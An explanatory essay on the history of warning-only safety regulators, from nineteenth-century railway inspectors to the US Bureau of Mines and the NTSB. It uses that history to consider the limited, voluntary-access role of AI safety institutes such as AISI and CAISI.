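# What warning-only regulators achieved before they gained enforcement power, and what that implies for AI safety institutes

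## What a warning-only regulator is

A warning-only regulator is a public body that can investigate a risk, publish its findings and recommend changes, but cannot order those changes, fine a firm or take a product off the market. Several safety regulators started this way, including the federal mine inspectors of the United States and the railroad commissioners of Massachusetts. Legislatures later gave some of these regulators enforcement power, which is legal authority to make a firm act or stop, by order, penalty, seizure or refusal of permission.

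Governments have recently set up bodies of the same kind for artificial intelligence, called AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The British one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It is a research organisation inside a government department. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use; Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and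 Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Both institutes rely on voluntary access, meaning that developers have no legal duty to let them test a model and can refuse. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute.

### The scale of powers

Regulatory powers differ in how tightly they bind the firm. From loosest to tightest, the steps are:

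1. Publish: report findings and recommend changes, to the firm or to everyone.
2. Enter and inspect: go onto the premises and look. Legal authority to do this, without authority to require changes, is a right of entry.
3. Compel information: demand documents, accounts or testimony.
4. Order changes: require a repair or a new procedure, or halt an operation.
5. Penalise: fine or prosecute a firm that breaks a rule or defies an order.
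6. Prohibit before sale: keep a product off the market until the regulator is satisfied. This is pre-market power.

Enforcement power starts at the fourth step. A body that can demand a company's accounts still counts as warning-only, because it can only force the company to disclose information. Some legislatures add a duty to reply, which requires whoever receives a recommendation to say publicly whether they will comply but leaves them free to reject the recommendation.

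Few agencies gain these powers in order. The United States Bureau of Mines came fairly close. Congress created it in 1910 to research and investigate, gave its inspectors a right of entry in 1941, and in 1952 let them order miners out of a coal mine in imminent danger, according to the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* from MSHA, the present federal mine safety agency. Other bodies held a power near the top of the scale over one part of an industry and none over the rest.

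| Body | Steps it held without enforcement power | Enforcement power |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts railroad commission (1869) | Publish, inspect, compel information | Piecemeal; by 1882 it could keep a new line closed until it certified the line as safe |
| British railway inspectors (1840) | Inspect new lines; from 1871, formal powers to investigate accidents and recommend | From 1842, over the opening of new lines |
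| US Bureau of Mines (1910) | Research and investigate; inspect from 1941 | Limited, from 1952 |
| US Bureau of Chemistry, later the FDA | Scientific work, until 1906 | Prosecution from 1906; pre-market power over new drugs from 1938 |
| US National Commission on Product Safety | Investigate and recommend | None |
| AISI (2023) | Test models with the developer's consent, publish | None |
| CAISI | Test models with the developer's consent, publish | None |

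The early Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could do more than warn, although people sometimes cite it as a warning-only regulator. *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (Janssen, 1981) dates the agency's start as a law enforcement organisation to the food and drug law of 1906, under which officials could prosecute a firm for mislabelling. They could not keep an untested drug off the market, because before 1938 a company needed no government approval to sell a new medicine, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains. The elixir that killed more than 100 people in 1937 was on sale legally. The agency's early record is thus evidence about a regulator that could prosecute firms but could not block untested drugs.

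The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had powers from its creation. Its predecessor, the National Commission on Product Safety, was the advisory body. British railway inspectors could postpone the opening of a new line on safety grounds from 1842, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015). They could only advise on lines that were already open, so any claim about what advice alone achieved on British railways has to rest on those lines.

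### Massachusetts and regulation by publicity

Charles Francis Adams Jr., a lawyer and writer on railroads, made an early case for regulating without power. He was the reputed author of the bill that created the Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1869, and he sat on the board for its first ten years. "The Commissioners have no power, except to recommend and report," he wrote in 1879. American Heritage's *Men Who Made the Rules* quotes the passage as an example of the "sunshine" approach to regulation. In 1874 he had called the commission "a species of lens". On this view, the commission could focus scattered and weak public opinion on a single company.

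*State Railroad Commissions* (Crafts, 1883), a friendly account written for the trade paper Railroad Gazette, describes how the board worked. The three commissioners examined every railroad in the state at least once a year. Companies had to supply information about their condition and operations on request. The board had to investigate any accident that killed someone. When it judged that a company needed to repair its track, add rolling stock, cut a fare or change how it ran its trains, it told the company so in writing and included the matter in its annual report to the legislature. If a company persisted in breaking the law, the board told the Attorney-General, who decided for himself whether to act.

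Crafts thought the lack of direct power was the board's real strength, because commissioners who could not give orders had to weigh their judgments and publish reasons that would persuade the public. But he also credited the legislature behind the board, which had an undisputed right to control the railroads and could turn ignored advice into a statute. A reserve threat is a firm's expectation that ignoring advice will bring a law, a lawsuit or action by another authority. The railroads felt this threat before the board existed. Crafts wrote that their more prudent managers disliked the bill but let it pass because they expected something harsher if they defeated it.

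So Adams's remark that publicity was the commissioners' only appeal cannot be quite right. In Massachusetts, their reports had a capable legislature behind them, and they might have achieved much less in a state where the railroads had no reason to fear the lawmakers.

Several other states gave their commissions more power. By 1883, according to the summary of state laws printed with Crafts's account, Michigan's commissioner could order repairs and stop trains, with heavy penalties for disobedience. Maine's commissioners could order passenger trains to stop before running over an unsafe road, and had to seek an injunction at once if the company disobeyed. In Missouri, a superintendent whose company defied an order faced two to ten years in prison if someone died as a result. Adams knew this alternative well, and in September 1875 he gave a speech in Wisconsin titled "Which Will Quickest Solve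 the Railroad Question: Force bills or Public Opinion?"

Massachusetts itself later gave its board powers beyond issuing opinions. Crafts noted that the legislature enlarged the board's duties from time to time, although the board never asked for more jurisdiction. The Massachusetts Public Service Commission's *Public Service Commission Law* (1914) contains a 1913 act that renamed the board and increased its powers again, 44 years after the board was founded.

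### Four routes from a warning to a change

A warning has no effect until somebody acts on it, whether that is a buyer, the firm itself, an authority with enforcement power, or a legislature.

Buyers are the obvious audience for a warning. A passenger who learns that a line is dangerous can travel another way. Missouri's law relied partly on this. If a railroad failed to repair a dangerous track in time, the commissioners had to announce the fact in a newspaper that circulated along the line. But buyers need an alternative, and railroads often left them none. Adams gave an example in *Railroads: Their Origin and Problems* (1878). A company was charging a customer about twenty dollars extra for each carload of wheat he took off a hundred miles before the end of the line. The Massachusetts commissioners argued that it was unjust to charge him for not hauling a car. The company replied that,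 if he preferred, it would haul the wheat past his door to the terminus and back, and charge him both ways. A customer with only one railroad could do nothing with the commissioners' opinion, however well they argued it.

A warning may also give the firm information that it lacked and welcomes. Harvey Wiley, the chemist often called the father of the 1906 food and drug law, expected enforcement to work largely this way. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a luncheon address about the 1938 drug law, describes his vision of chemists testing products and explaining the violations to offenders, who would then mend their ways. The Massachusetts commissioners did something similar when they inspected bridges and track alongside each company's experts, who in most cases promptly followed their suggestions. This kind of warning needs no publicity, but it gives a firm no reason to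 change if the firm already knows about the danger and has decided to accept it.

A regulator without enforcement power can report problems to an authority that may have it. Under a 1947 federal law, American mine inspectors who found a violation notified the state mine agency as well as the operator. Similarly, on 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and proposed four principles for AI safety (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles do not bind any developer, which illustrates the usual difficulty with this approach, since whoever receives the warning chooses how much of their power to use.

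The slowest route is to build the case for a law. The Massachusetts commissioners found that railroads kept their accounts so differently that nobody could compare one company's costs with another's. They recommended a uniform system, and the legislature let them prescribe one. From 1871 to 1873 they also pressed a larger idea, that the state should take over the Fitchburg Railroad and run it in competition with the private lines, but they did not succeed and dropped it. Even a strong case may have to wait for a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. The American drug bill of 1938 had been stalled in Congress for five years before the elixir deaths led to its passage, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history of its own laws.

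It is often impossible to tell why companies acted on a warning. A company that repaired a bridge after a critical report may have learned from the report, or it may have feared its passengers, the Attorney-General or the legislature. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement needs to know which, because public attention to the reports can't replace companies' expectation that the legislature will act.

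### How to judge success

Histories of warning-only regulators measure success by reports issued, recommendations adopted and harm reduced. Each measure requires an estimate of what would have happened without the regulator.

A report adds something only if companies, newspapers and courts would not have brought out the same facts, so a count of reports shows only that the staff were busy. The Massachusetts accounts do fairly well on this test. Before the commissioners intervened, the railroads' returns were useless for comparing one road with another, and one company's figures could differ markedly from year to year just because of careless bookkeeping.

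Adoption is closer to what matters, but the adoption rate depends heavily on which recommendations are counted. Crafts wrote that companies promptly satisfied nearly every recommendation that followed a specific complaint. But when the board urged all railroads to reduce their rates, a few complied to some extent. Commissioners who depend on goodwill also have a reason to ask for what companies will accept, so a high adoption rate may reflect modest requests. Even a rate of 90 per cent can hide a firm that ignores a recommendation most of its peers have adopted, and that firm may be the one most likely to have an accident.

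The Revere disaster shows how hard the comparison is even in a favourable case. The disaster, a collision on the Eastern Railroad in the board's early years, killed 31 people and injured at least 60. The commissioners investigated and recommended brakes that the locomotive crew could operate, stronger cars, more use of the telegraph, and the block system, which admits one train at a time to a section of track. The Eastern Railroad, under new management, adopted all of these improvements. Other companies were doubtful at first but gradually adopted many of them. Crafts judged that they did so "probably at a much earlier date" than they would have without the commission.

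He did not test that "probably", and his own account contains two rival explanations. One is that the crash had frightened the managers of the busier railroads and shown them that damages could drain their treasuries. The other is that railroads elsewhere had already tried the equipment. Massachusetts trains would surely have got better brakes eventually, so the commission's contribution is the number of years by which it sped up the change, which can't be worked out from a list of adopted recommendations.

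Harm is the most important measure of a regulator's results, but it is also the one that other causes affect most. The Office of Rail and Road compared 788 deaths among British railway workers in 1874 with four in 2014–15. Technology, law and working habits all changed in those 140 years, and the figures include no comparison group. Adrian Ling, the office's longest-serving inspector, credited some of the gains in passenger safety to legislation passed after disasters. He credited the gains in staff safety mainly to a change in culture, which he thought inspectors had helped bring about by "nagging the industry". His account is plausible and draws on his own experience, but the death counts don't show whether it is right.

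Short periods can also mislead, because large accidents are rare and the years after a terrible one will usually look better whatever the regulator does. Comparing similar places under different rules partly avoids this problem. The American states of the 1880s nearly allow such a comparison, since Michigan's commissioner could stop a train, while the Massachusetts board could only write to the company if the line was already open. Comparing the two states' accident rates would be more informative than looking at either state's trend alone, although differences in traffic and track would still affect the result.

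## Adoption counts: railway inspectors and accident investigators

British railways offer a closer comparison than the American states do, because from 1842 the same inspectors could veto new lines but only give advice on old ones. They worked for the Board of Trade, the government department then responsible for railways, and pressed for much the same signalling on both kinds of line. From 1873 Parliament made the companies report every year how far they had complied, so we have counts of adoption.

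### How the inspectors worked

The first inspectors took up their posts under an 1840 law, according to *The story of HMRI* (2022), a short history by ORR, the present rail regulator. Nearly all were officers of the Royal Engineers. Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)* credits one of them, Charles Hutchinson, with about 6,500 inspections and 1,100 accident inquiries between 1867 and 1895.

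Before a new line opened, an inspector examined the works, the track and the arrangements for running trains. If he thought opening it would endanger the public, he reported his reasons, and the Board could postpone the opening for a month. The Board could renew the postponement monthly until the company met the inspector's requirements, under the procedure in the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*.

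Accident inquiries at first had a weaker legal basis. In an 1865 debate reported in Hansard, Thomas Milner Gibson, the Board's president, conceded that perhaps no Act authorised them. He said the Board sent an inspector, who looked at the track and rolling stock and asked the company for information, which no company had ever refused. The Board then sent his report to the company for a reply, and published it to bring public opinion to bear. Parliament gave the inquiries a clear legal basis in the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*. The Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, allowed an inspector to enter any railway premises, summon staff and demand papers, but denied him "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

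It took a law to make the companies report what equipment they had. In July 1869 a member of parliament asked for figures on collisions with and without one of the devices the inspectors favoured. Eight months later, according to Hansard, a minister admitted that the Board still could not supply them because about half the companies had ignored its circular. The 1873 Act required every company to file a return by 15 February each year, with a fine of up to £5 for each day it was late. Companies had to record the number of places where their signalling did and did not meet the inspectors' usual requirements, and the miles they worked under each system. A further Act in 1878 extended the returns to brakes, but neither Act fined companies for lacking the equipment.

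### The three devices

The inspectors' recommendations came back again and again to three pieces of equipment.

The block system, which the Massachusetts commissioners also recommended after the Revere collision, keeps trains apart by distance, by allowing only one train in each section of track. Early railways kept them apart by time, sending the second train a fixed number of minutes after the first. This fails when the first train breaks down. In an 1856 Board of Trade report, the inspector Captain Henry Tyler judged a five-minute interval inadequate for this reason among others. The textbook *First Principles of Railway Signalling* describes how block working is done. The signalman at the start of a section uses a coded bell to ask the next signalman whether the line is clear. The second signalman accepts the train only if the previous one has gone. He also looks for a lamp on the previous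 train's last vehicle, because a missing lamp means that part of the train may still be in the section.

Interlocking prevents a signalman from setting the points (the movable rails that direct a train) for one track and the signal for another, which could cause a collision. It brings the levers together in one frame and connects them, so that a lever will not move unless the others are in a safe position. A simple double-track junction had six levers and therefore 64 possible settings, of which only 13 were safe, and interlocking made the other 51 impossible.

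A continuous brake acts on vehicles all along the train. The inspectors wanted one that was also automatic. In the simple vacuum brake, the driver creates a vacuum in a pipe to apply the brakes, so they fail if the pipe breaks. In an automatic brake, a vacuum or, in some designs, compressed air holds the brakes off, so any break in the pipe applies them, and if the train comes apart, both parts stop.

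### New lines and old lines

The veto worked even on companies that disagreed with the inspectors. In June 1866 the Midland Railway formally protested at having to install interlocking before it could open new lines. It complied, but said it was acting against its own convictions. By 1889 the block system had also been compulsory on new lines "for many years past", Hutchinson wrote in the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*.

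On old lines, adoption depended on the company. The railway between Newry and Armagh, in the north of Ireland, opened in August 1864, just too early to fall under the block requirement, and still did not have the block system twenty-five years later.

The Board's main effort on brakes was a circular of 30 August 1877, which urged the companies to decide at once and act together because there was no reason for further delay. Inspectors repeated the advice in their reports on several hundred accidents over the next twelve years. By June 1889 about 60 per cent of English rolling stock had a brake that met the Board's conditions. Another 22 per cent had a continuous brake that did not meet them, and 18 per cent had none, compared with 40 per cent in Scotland. According to Hansard, Francis Channing, a member of parliament who campaigned on railway safety, put these figures to the Board's president,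 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, who accepted them as practically correct.

The companies had therefore voluntarily adopted much of what the inspectors recommended. But a national share for signalling overstates the effect of advice, because it includes every line that opened under the veto. Comparing new lines with old ones somewhat understates that effect. A company can equip a line more cheaply while building it, so part of the gap is probably a difference in cost. A company with a finished railway and no income from it also has every reason to settle quickly.

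### A holdout: the Great Northern of Ireland

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which had absorbed the Newry and Armagh line in 1879, held out against all three devices. In July 1889, 23 of the 518 miles it worked (4.4 per cent) were on the block system. Hicks Beach confirmed in Hansard that none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements. The inspectors also recommended a brake vehicle, with a guard in it, at the tail of every train. When a member asked about reports that the company left it off its fast mail trains between Derry and Dublin, Hicks Beach replied that the Board had "no power to enforce this precaution".

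By the end of 1890 the company had the block system on 14 per cent of its double line and less than 9 per cent of its single line, a smaller proportion than any other sizeable railway in the United Kingdom. It met the inspectors' requirements for interlocking in 125 of 473 cases, or 26 per cent.

| Date | Railway | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1889 | English companies | Rolling stock with a brake that met the Board's conditions | About 60% |
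| June 1889 | Scottish companies | Vehicles with any continuous brake | 60% |
| July 1889 | Great Northern of Ireland | Engines and carriages with a brake that met the conditions | None |
| July 1889 | Great Northern of Ireland | Miles on the block system | 4% |
| End of 1890 | Great Northern of Ireland | Double line on the block system | 14% |
| Reported June 1891 | Great Northern of Ireland | Cases that met the interlocking requirement | 26% |

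The English average would not have helped a passenger choose a train in Ulster, and it did not help the Board deal with the Great Northern, which had read the same circular as the other railways.

Money probably explains much of the delay. Hansard records that when Parliament debated compulsion in August 1889, W. M. Murphy, a Dublin MP, wanted changes "in the interests of weak companies". The Board later let the Great Northern raise £60,220 of extra capital to meet its legal obligations, or about £111 for each of the 541 miles it then operated. The company could perhaps have raised some of this money before it was compelled to, although the new law made borrowing easier.

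### Armagh and the Act of 1889

On 12 June 1889 a Great Northern excursion train left Armagh for the coast at Warrenpoint, carrying Sunday school children and others in 15 vehicles. The engine stalled on a steep bank about 200 yards from the top. Mr Elliott, the company's chief clerk at Dundalk, was in charge and had the crew divide the train so that the engine could take the front part on first. The train had the simple vacuum brake, so uncoupling the pipe released the brakes on the rear ten vehicles, leaving only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels to hold them. When the driver eased back to restart, the front part bumped the rear part, which ran away down the hill. After a mile and a half it struck the next passenger train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. Hutchinson counted 78 dead and 260 injured in his report of 8 July, and the final death toll was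 80.

Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible. Elliott had ignored the company's own rules, which required a guard to stay in his van until he was sure his brake would hold the train, and another man to go back and stop any train behind. Hutchinson also repeated the journey with the same engine and a similar load. A more experienced driver climbed the bank without difficulty, and the hand brake alone held the rear ten vehicles. The deaths therefore depended on mistakes by several people, which would hardly have mattered with an automatic brake, because parting the pipe would have locked the wheels. Hutchinson thought such a brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The block system would have kept the second train standing at Armagh and made the impact much less serious.

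Hicks Beach had promised legislation before the crash, and he now told the Commons that he would try to legislate that session if Hutchinson's findings supported it. His first bill covered the equipment at issue in Armagh, level crossings, and the couplings between goods wagons, where railwaymen were crushed between the buffers every year. He said on 23 July that the coupling clauses had met "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard), and he withdrew the bill and brought in a shorter one a week later. One supporter blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. The shorter bill became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision and twelve years to the day after the brake circular. The disaster had led Parliament to pass the measures that would have prevented or softened it, but the coupling clauses, which addressed a danger that killed workers one at a time,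 had to wait.

The Act let the Board order a company, within a set time, to:

- adopt the block system on any line open to passengers;
- interlock the points and signals on those lines;
- use continuous brakes on all passenger trains.

The Irish Statute Book lists five conditions for the brakes. They had to act instantly when the driver or guards applied them, apply themselves if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be durable and easy to maintain. The Board had to consider the traffic on each line and hear the company before making an order. Under the Act, a company that disobeyed could be taken before the Railway and Canal Commission. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour, who took the bill through the Lords, said that some companies had been "backward" and needed further pressure. Another peer noted in the same debate that companies could now exceed their normal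 borrowing limits to pay for the work.

The Great Northern was slow to comply. In March 1890 two of its trains, running towards each other on one track, stopped about 50 yards apart. Hicks Beach reported in Hansard that the directors blamed an officer's error and did not think the block system would have helped. In all of 1890 the company put 16 more miles on the block system. The Board made its order on 20 November 1890, almost fifteen months after the Act, and gave the company 18 months to finish. By June 1891, with the order in force and the extra capital authorised, the company was assuring the Board that it would do everything necessary, according to Hansard.

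The company had just suffered a terrible accident on its own line, an official report had partly blamed the missing equipment, and Parliament had passed a law with the company's failings in view. It still converted only those 16 miles, about 3 per cent of its network, in the following calendar year. It may have been waiting, sensibly enough, to learn exactly what the Board would order before it spent the money. Either way, shame and publicity did not hurry this holdout much, and a legal deadline appears to have had more effect.

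By 1898 every double-track line in Britain, about 19,000 kilometres, used the block system, according to French railway engineer Mange's 1898 study of British practice, *Note sur l'organisation et le fonctionnement du block system*.

### The argument about responsibility

For most of this period the Board did not want the power to give orders. Officials and ministers feared that companies would stop feeling responsible for their own safety if they followed government rules.

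In 1841, soon after the inspectorate was created, a Commons committee considered giving the Board control over how companies ran their trains. The Board's political head and the first Inspector General of Railways both favoured the idea, but the leading railway engineers opposed it, and the committee, which included Sir Robert Peel, decided against it. By 1865 the former Inspector General had changed his mind. He told the Commons that companies had generally followed the Board's suggestions, and that the cost of wrecked carriages, lost traffic and compensation already amounted to a heavy fine. A railway director predicted that under official rules the company would blame the rules after each accident, and the Board would blame the company for misapplying them.

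Viscount Bury made the fullest case against giving the Board compulsory powers in a Lords speech in April 1877, reported in Hansard. He drew on evidence that Tyler and the Board's senior official, Thomas Farrer, had given to a Royal Commission on railway accidents. Bury argued that if the Board could give orders, it would become responsible for the whole line, and the state would have to take over the railways. He said compulsion would also stop invention, because a company that had installed the official brake would not look for a better one. Tyler thought it extremely unwise to make the Board choose between rival designs. Bury also argued that the railways were already safe, since train accidents had killed 155 passengers in about 1.86 billion journeys between 1872 and 1875, or one in 12 million.

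George Bentinck, who had chaired an earlier inquiry into accidents, had answered some of this in 1865. He said new duties would add to a company's responsibility, since it would have to take the official precautions as well as its own. He did not believe compensation deterred companies enough, because the sums they paid had risen by half in a year and the accidents went on. He also described talking to a manager whose cramped stations had led to the deaths of 19 railway workers. Enlarging them would cost £20,000, and the manager feared the shareholders. Another member refused to believe the story until Bentinck named the company.

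The later history gives the Board's argument some support. In its 1866 protest, the Midland clearly did what the Board feared, declaring that it would "decline the responsibility" for interlocking it had installed under compulsion. Bury's worry about invention also had some basis, because most companies had done what the law required and no more. Mange found that 94 per cent of British double-track mileage used the simplest form of block working, in which nothing physically stopped a signalman from disregarding the instruments. Safer versions, with locks between the instruments and the signals, covered only about 1,200 kilometres.

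But responsibility for the line at Armagh was undivided, as Bury wanted. For 25 years the companies that owned the line decided how it was signalled, and they changed nothing. Most of the official blame for the crash fell on a clerk. If divided responsibility made railways more dangerous, the effect should also have appeared on new lines, where the Board had been setting requirements for decades. Bury did not compare new lines with existing ones, although he had a Royal Commission's evidence to draw on. He also predicted that continuous brakes would cause more danger than they prevented, but ten years later the Brighton railway published a list of accidents that its automatic brakes had averted.

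Parliament met the strongest objection in the 1889 Act by setting conditions that several existing brakes already satisfied and leaving companies free to choose their block instruments. Bury himself had suggested a similar approach in 1877, in which Parliament would write the requirements into law and the Board could waive them. The responsibility argument is a good reason for a regulator not to run a company's daily operations, but a much weaker reason for letting a company go without equipment that most of its peers have already proved.

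The Board's reluctance also weakened its advice. According to Hansard, the government said in April 1877 that it would ask the companies what they would do voluntarily before deciding on a law, and the following January a minister still hoped that satisfactory answers to a circular on brakes would make legislation unnecessary. The possibility of a law was a threat held in reserve, and many companies did fit brakes over the next decade. But a company that had watched the government wait for twelve years could reasonably guess that no law was coming soon.

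### Why companies adopted the equipment

None of the returns recorded why companies adopted the block system, and on busy lines they had a commercial reason to do so. The system paid for itself there by letting trains follow one another safely at intervals of two or three minutes, so the same track could carry more traffic.

The United States gives some idea of how the block system spread without a national inspectorate pressing for it. American railroads had the system on 48,743 miles of line by September 1906, before any federal law required it, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Block-Signal Systems and Appliances for the Automatic Control of Railway Trains* (1907). Some had adopted it because of dense traffic, some after collisions and large damages claims, and some because their managers saw its value early. The Commission concluded that this mixture made it "impossible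 to clearly connect causes and results". Some managers had refused to act until statistics justified the expense, which happened only after many passengers had been killed or injured.

The British figures must reflect the same mixture. On a crowded English main line, the company had a commercial interest in doing what the inspectors advised, so adoption there is weak evidence that the advice had any effect. The Great Northern of Ireland is a better test because it probably had less to gain from running trains close together. It installed the block system on 4 per cent of its line on the inspectors' advice.

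### The National Transportation Safety Board

Britain stopped relying on advice for these three devices in 1889, but the United States still relies on advice from its accident investigators. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The NTSB investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it has never been able to order anyone to make them.

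Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB addresses to the Secretary. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse, and must give reasons for a refusal. This duty covers the department's own regulators, such as those for aviation and railways, which can then turn a recommendation into a binding rule. That law places no such duty on airlines, railroads, manufacturers or state governments, though many of them answer anyway.

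The NTSB has for years put its acceptance rate at more than 80 per cent, which is impressive for a body with no power to compel. The figure depends on how the NTSB's own staff classify each reply. While the recipient is still working on a recommendation, the NTSB lists it as open and notes whether the response so far is acceptable. It later closes the recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable. It may accept an alternative to what it asked for. It may also close a recommendation because it has reconsidered it, replaced it with a newer one or found that it no longer applies.

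Suppose an investigator issues 100 recommendations, closes 60 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, and still has 25 open. Its acceptance rate is 80 per cent if it counts only closed recommendations and 60 per cent if it counts all of them. The difference is largest for recommendations that recipients find expensive, since those tend to stay open longest. Both rates also give a new warning label the same weight as a new braking system for every railroad in the country.

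The NTSB's best-known long wait was for one such system, positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB first called for automatic protection of this kind in 1970, after a head-on collision in Darien, Connecticut, and in 1990 it put the idea on its first list of most wanted improvements. Railroads objected to the cost, and the federal railway regulator did not require it nationally. In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran past a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required the system on the main passenger routes and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals by the end of 2015. It later extended the deadline, and the railroads finished in December 2020, fifty years after the first recommendation.

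## Death rates and inspection reports: the United States Bureau of Mines

The railway records are mostly counts of equipment, but American coal mining also has long-running records of deaths. The Bureau of Mines, the federal agency concerned with coal mine safety, gained its powers one at a time over almost sixty years. Its engineers gave much the same advice throughout, so the industry's response at each stage is some evidence of what each new power added to that advice.

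### From research to fines

Explosions killed more than 600 American coal miners in December 1907. The worst, at Monongah in West Virginia, killed 362 and remains the country's deadliest mine disaster. A fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 people in November 1909. *The Cherry Mine Disaster of 1909* (Aldrich 1997) traces the creation of the Bureau in 1910 to these disasters. But according to Graebner's *Coalmining Safety in the Progressive Period*, a few federal officials had taken an interest in mine safety earlier.

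The 1910 law denied the Bureau's staff "any right or authority" to inspect or supervise mines in any state. Edward Wieck quoted the clause in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* (1942). Until 1941 the Bureau's engineers needed permission to enter even a mine that had just exploded. Their powers grew after that.

| Year | Preceding event | What federal inspectors could do |
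|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Monongah, 1907: 362 dead | Research and investigate, with permission |
| 1941 | Six disasters in 1940: 277 dead | Enter and inspect any coal mine, and publish the findings |
| 1946 | Government takeover of the mines | Inspect against a federal safety code and, temporarily, close mines in imminent danger |
| 1947 | Centralia, 1947: 111 dead | Report violations of the code to the operator and the state |
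| 1952 | West Frankfort, 1951: 119 dead | Issue violation notices, and order miners out of the larger underground mines in imminent danger |
| 1969 | Farmington, 1968: 78 dead | Inspect every underground coal mine four times a year, with a fine for every violation and criminal penalties for deliberate ones |

The 1941 law began as a bill that the United Mine Workers sponsored in 1939. The Senate passed it in January 1940, but it stalled in the House while coal companies, heads of state mining departments and several governors opposed it. The explosions of 1940 changed some minds. A West Virginia congressman who had opposed the bill reintroduced it in 1941, after an explosion in his home district, and the House passed a slightly different version with nobody speaking against it.

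The 1946 step came from a national strike, after which the federal government took possession of the soft-coal mines. On 29 May the Secretary of the Interior agreed with the union that federal inspectors would check the mines against a safety code. Westfield (1962), in *Administration of the Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*, records that the inspectors could also close a mine they considered imminently dangerous. They lost that authority when the government gave the mines back on 30 June 1947, three months after the Centralia explosion. The first change in federal power after that disaster was therefore a reduction. Under the law that Congress passed in August, inspectors could only report violations, and the safety standards expired after a year.

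Even the 1952 Act was narrow. It covered about 2,000 mines, according to *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* (Forbes, 1955). It exempted some 5,300 underground mines with fewer than 15 workers below ground, and all strip mines, which dig coal from the surface. It dealt only with explosions, fires, floods and accidents to the trains and hoists that carried miners, which together had caused less than 10 per cent of coal-mining deaths. Congress deliberately left the other causes of death to the states. An operator could face a civil penalty for defying an order or turning an inspector away, but not for breaking a safety rule. Congress extended the Act to the small underground mines in 1966.

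### What the Bureau produced without power

On 30 October 1911 the Bureau blew up coal dust in its own experimental mine at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh, before an audience of mining people. The air contained no methane, the flammable gas that seeps from coal. According to *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010), the test helped prove that dust could explode in a mine without gas. A small blast lifts dust off the floor and walls, the flame ignites it, and the pressure lifts more dust ahead of the flame. This meant that every dry, dusty mine was at risk, including those where nobody had ever found gas.

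One remedy was to use explosives that started fewer fires. The Bureau ran over 10,000 tests on explosives in 1912, and it approved as "permissible" those with a shorter and cooler flame than black powder. Mines adopted them slowly, though the exact pace is unclear because Breslin gives two sets of figures. In one, the permissible share of explosives rose from about 1 per cent in 1907 to about half in 1929. In the other, it was already about 10 per cent in 1910 and did not pass half until 1940. Black powder remained legal in some underground coal mines until 1966.

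The Bureau's work also led manufacturers to make safer electrical equipment, as well as cap lamps to replace the open flames that miners wore on their heads. Breslin gives no adoption figures for the lamps, but 1,200 mines kept using open-flame lights until the first year of the 1952 Act, decades after the safer lamps became available.

The other remedy was rock dusting, which means spreading powdered rock over the coal dust. An explosion lifts both, and the rock absorbs heat until the flame dies. Some mines tried it as early as 1912, and the Bureau had confirmed by 1922 that it helped. Silverman (1927), in *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in a labour magazine, put the cost at less than a quarter of a cent per ton of coal and wrote that rock dust had saved more than a thousand men in an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, the year before. Only six states required it. Breslin's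 figures for underground soft-coal mines are:

| Year | Share of mines using rock dust | Share of underground output from those mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| 1940 | 9.1% | 55.7% |
| 1950 | 29.7% | 84.5% |

By 1940 most large mines had accepted the advice to use rock dust and most small mines had not, so adoption looks like a failure in one column and a fair success in the other. Neither column measures how well mines applied the dust, and many that used it in the 1940s probably used it badly. Poor rock dusting seems to have been partly to blame for the 1951 explosion, also at West Frankfort.

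Roof bolts spread much faster. These are steel rods that clamp the layers of rock above a tunnel into a single strong beam. The Bureau helped one company test them in a coal mine in 1947 and then promoted them. By 1957, more than half of underground soft coal came from mines that used them. Bolts replaced many of the wooden posts that got in the way of machinery, so they helped production as well as safety. Rock dust did not help production, and mines had to keep applying it as the coal face moved.

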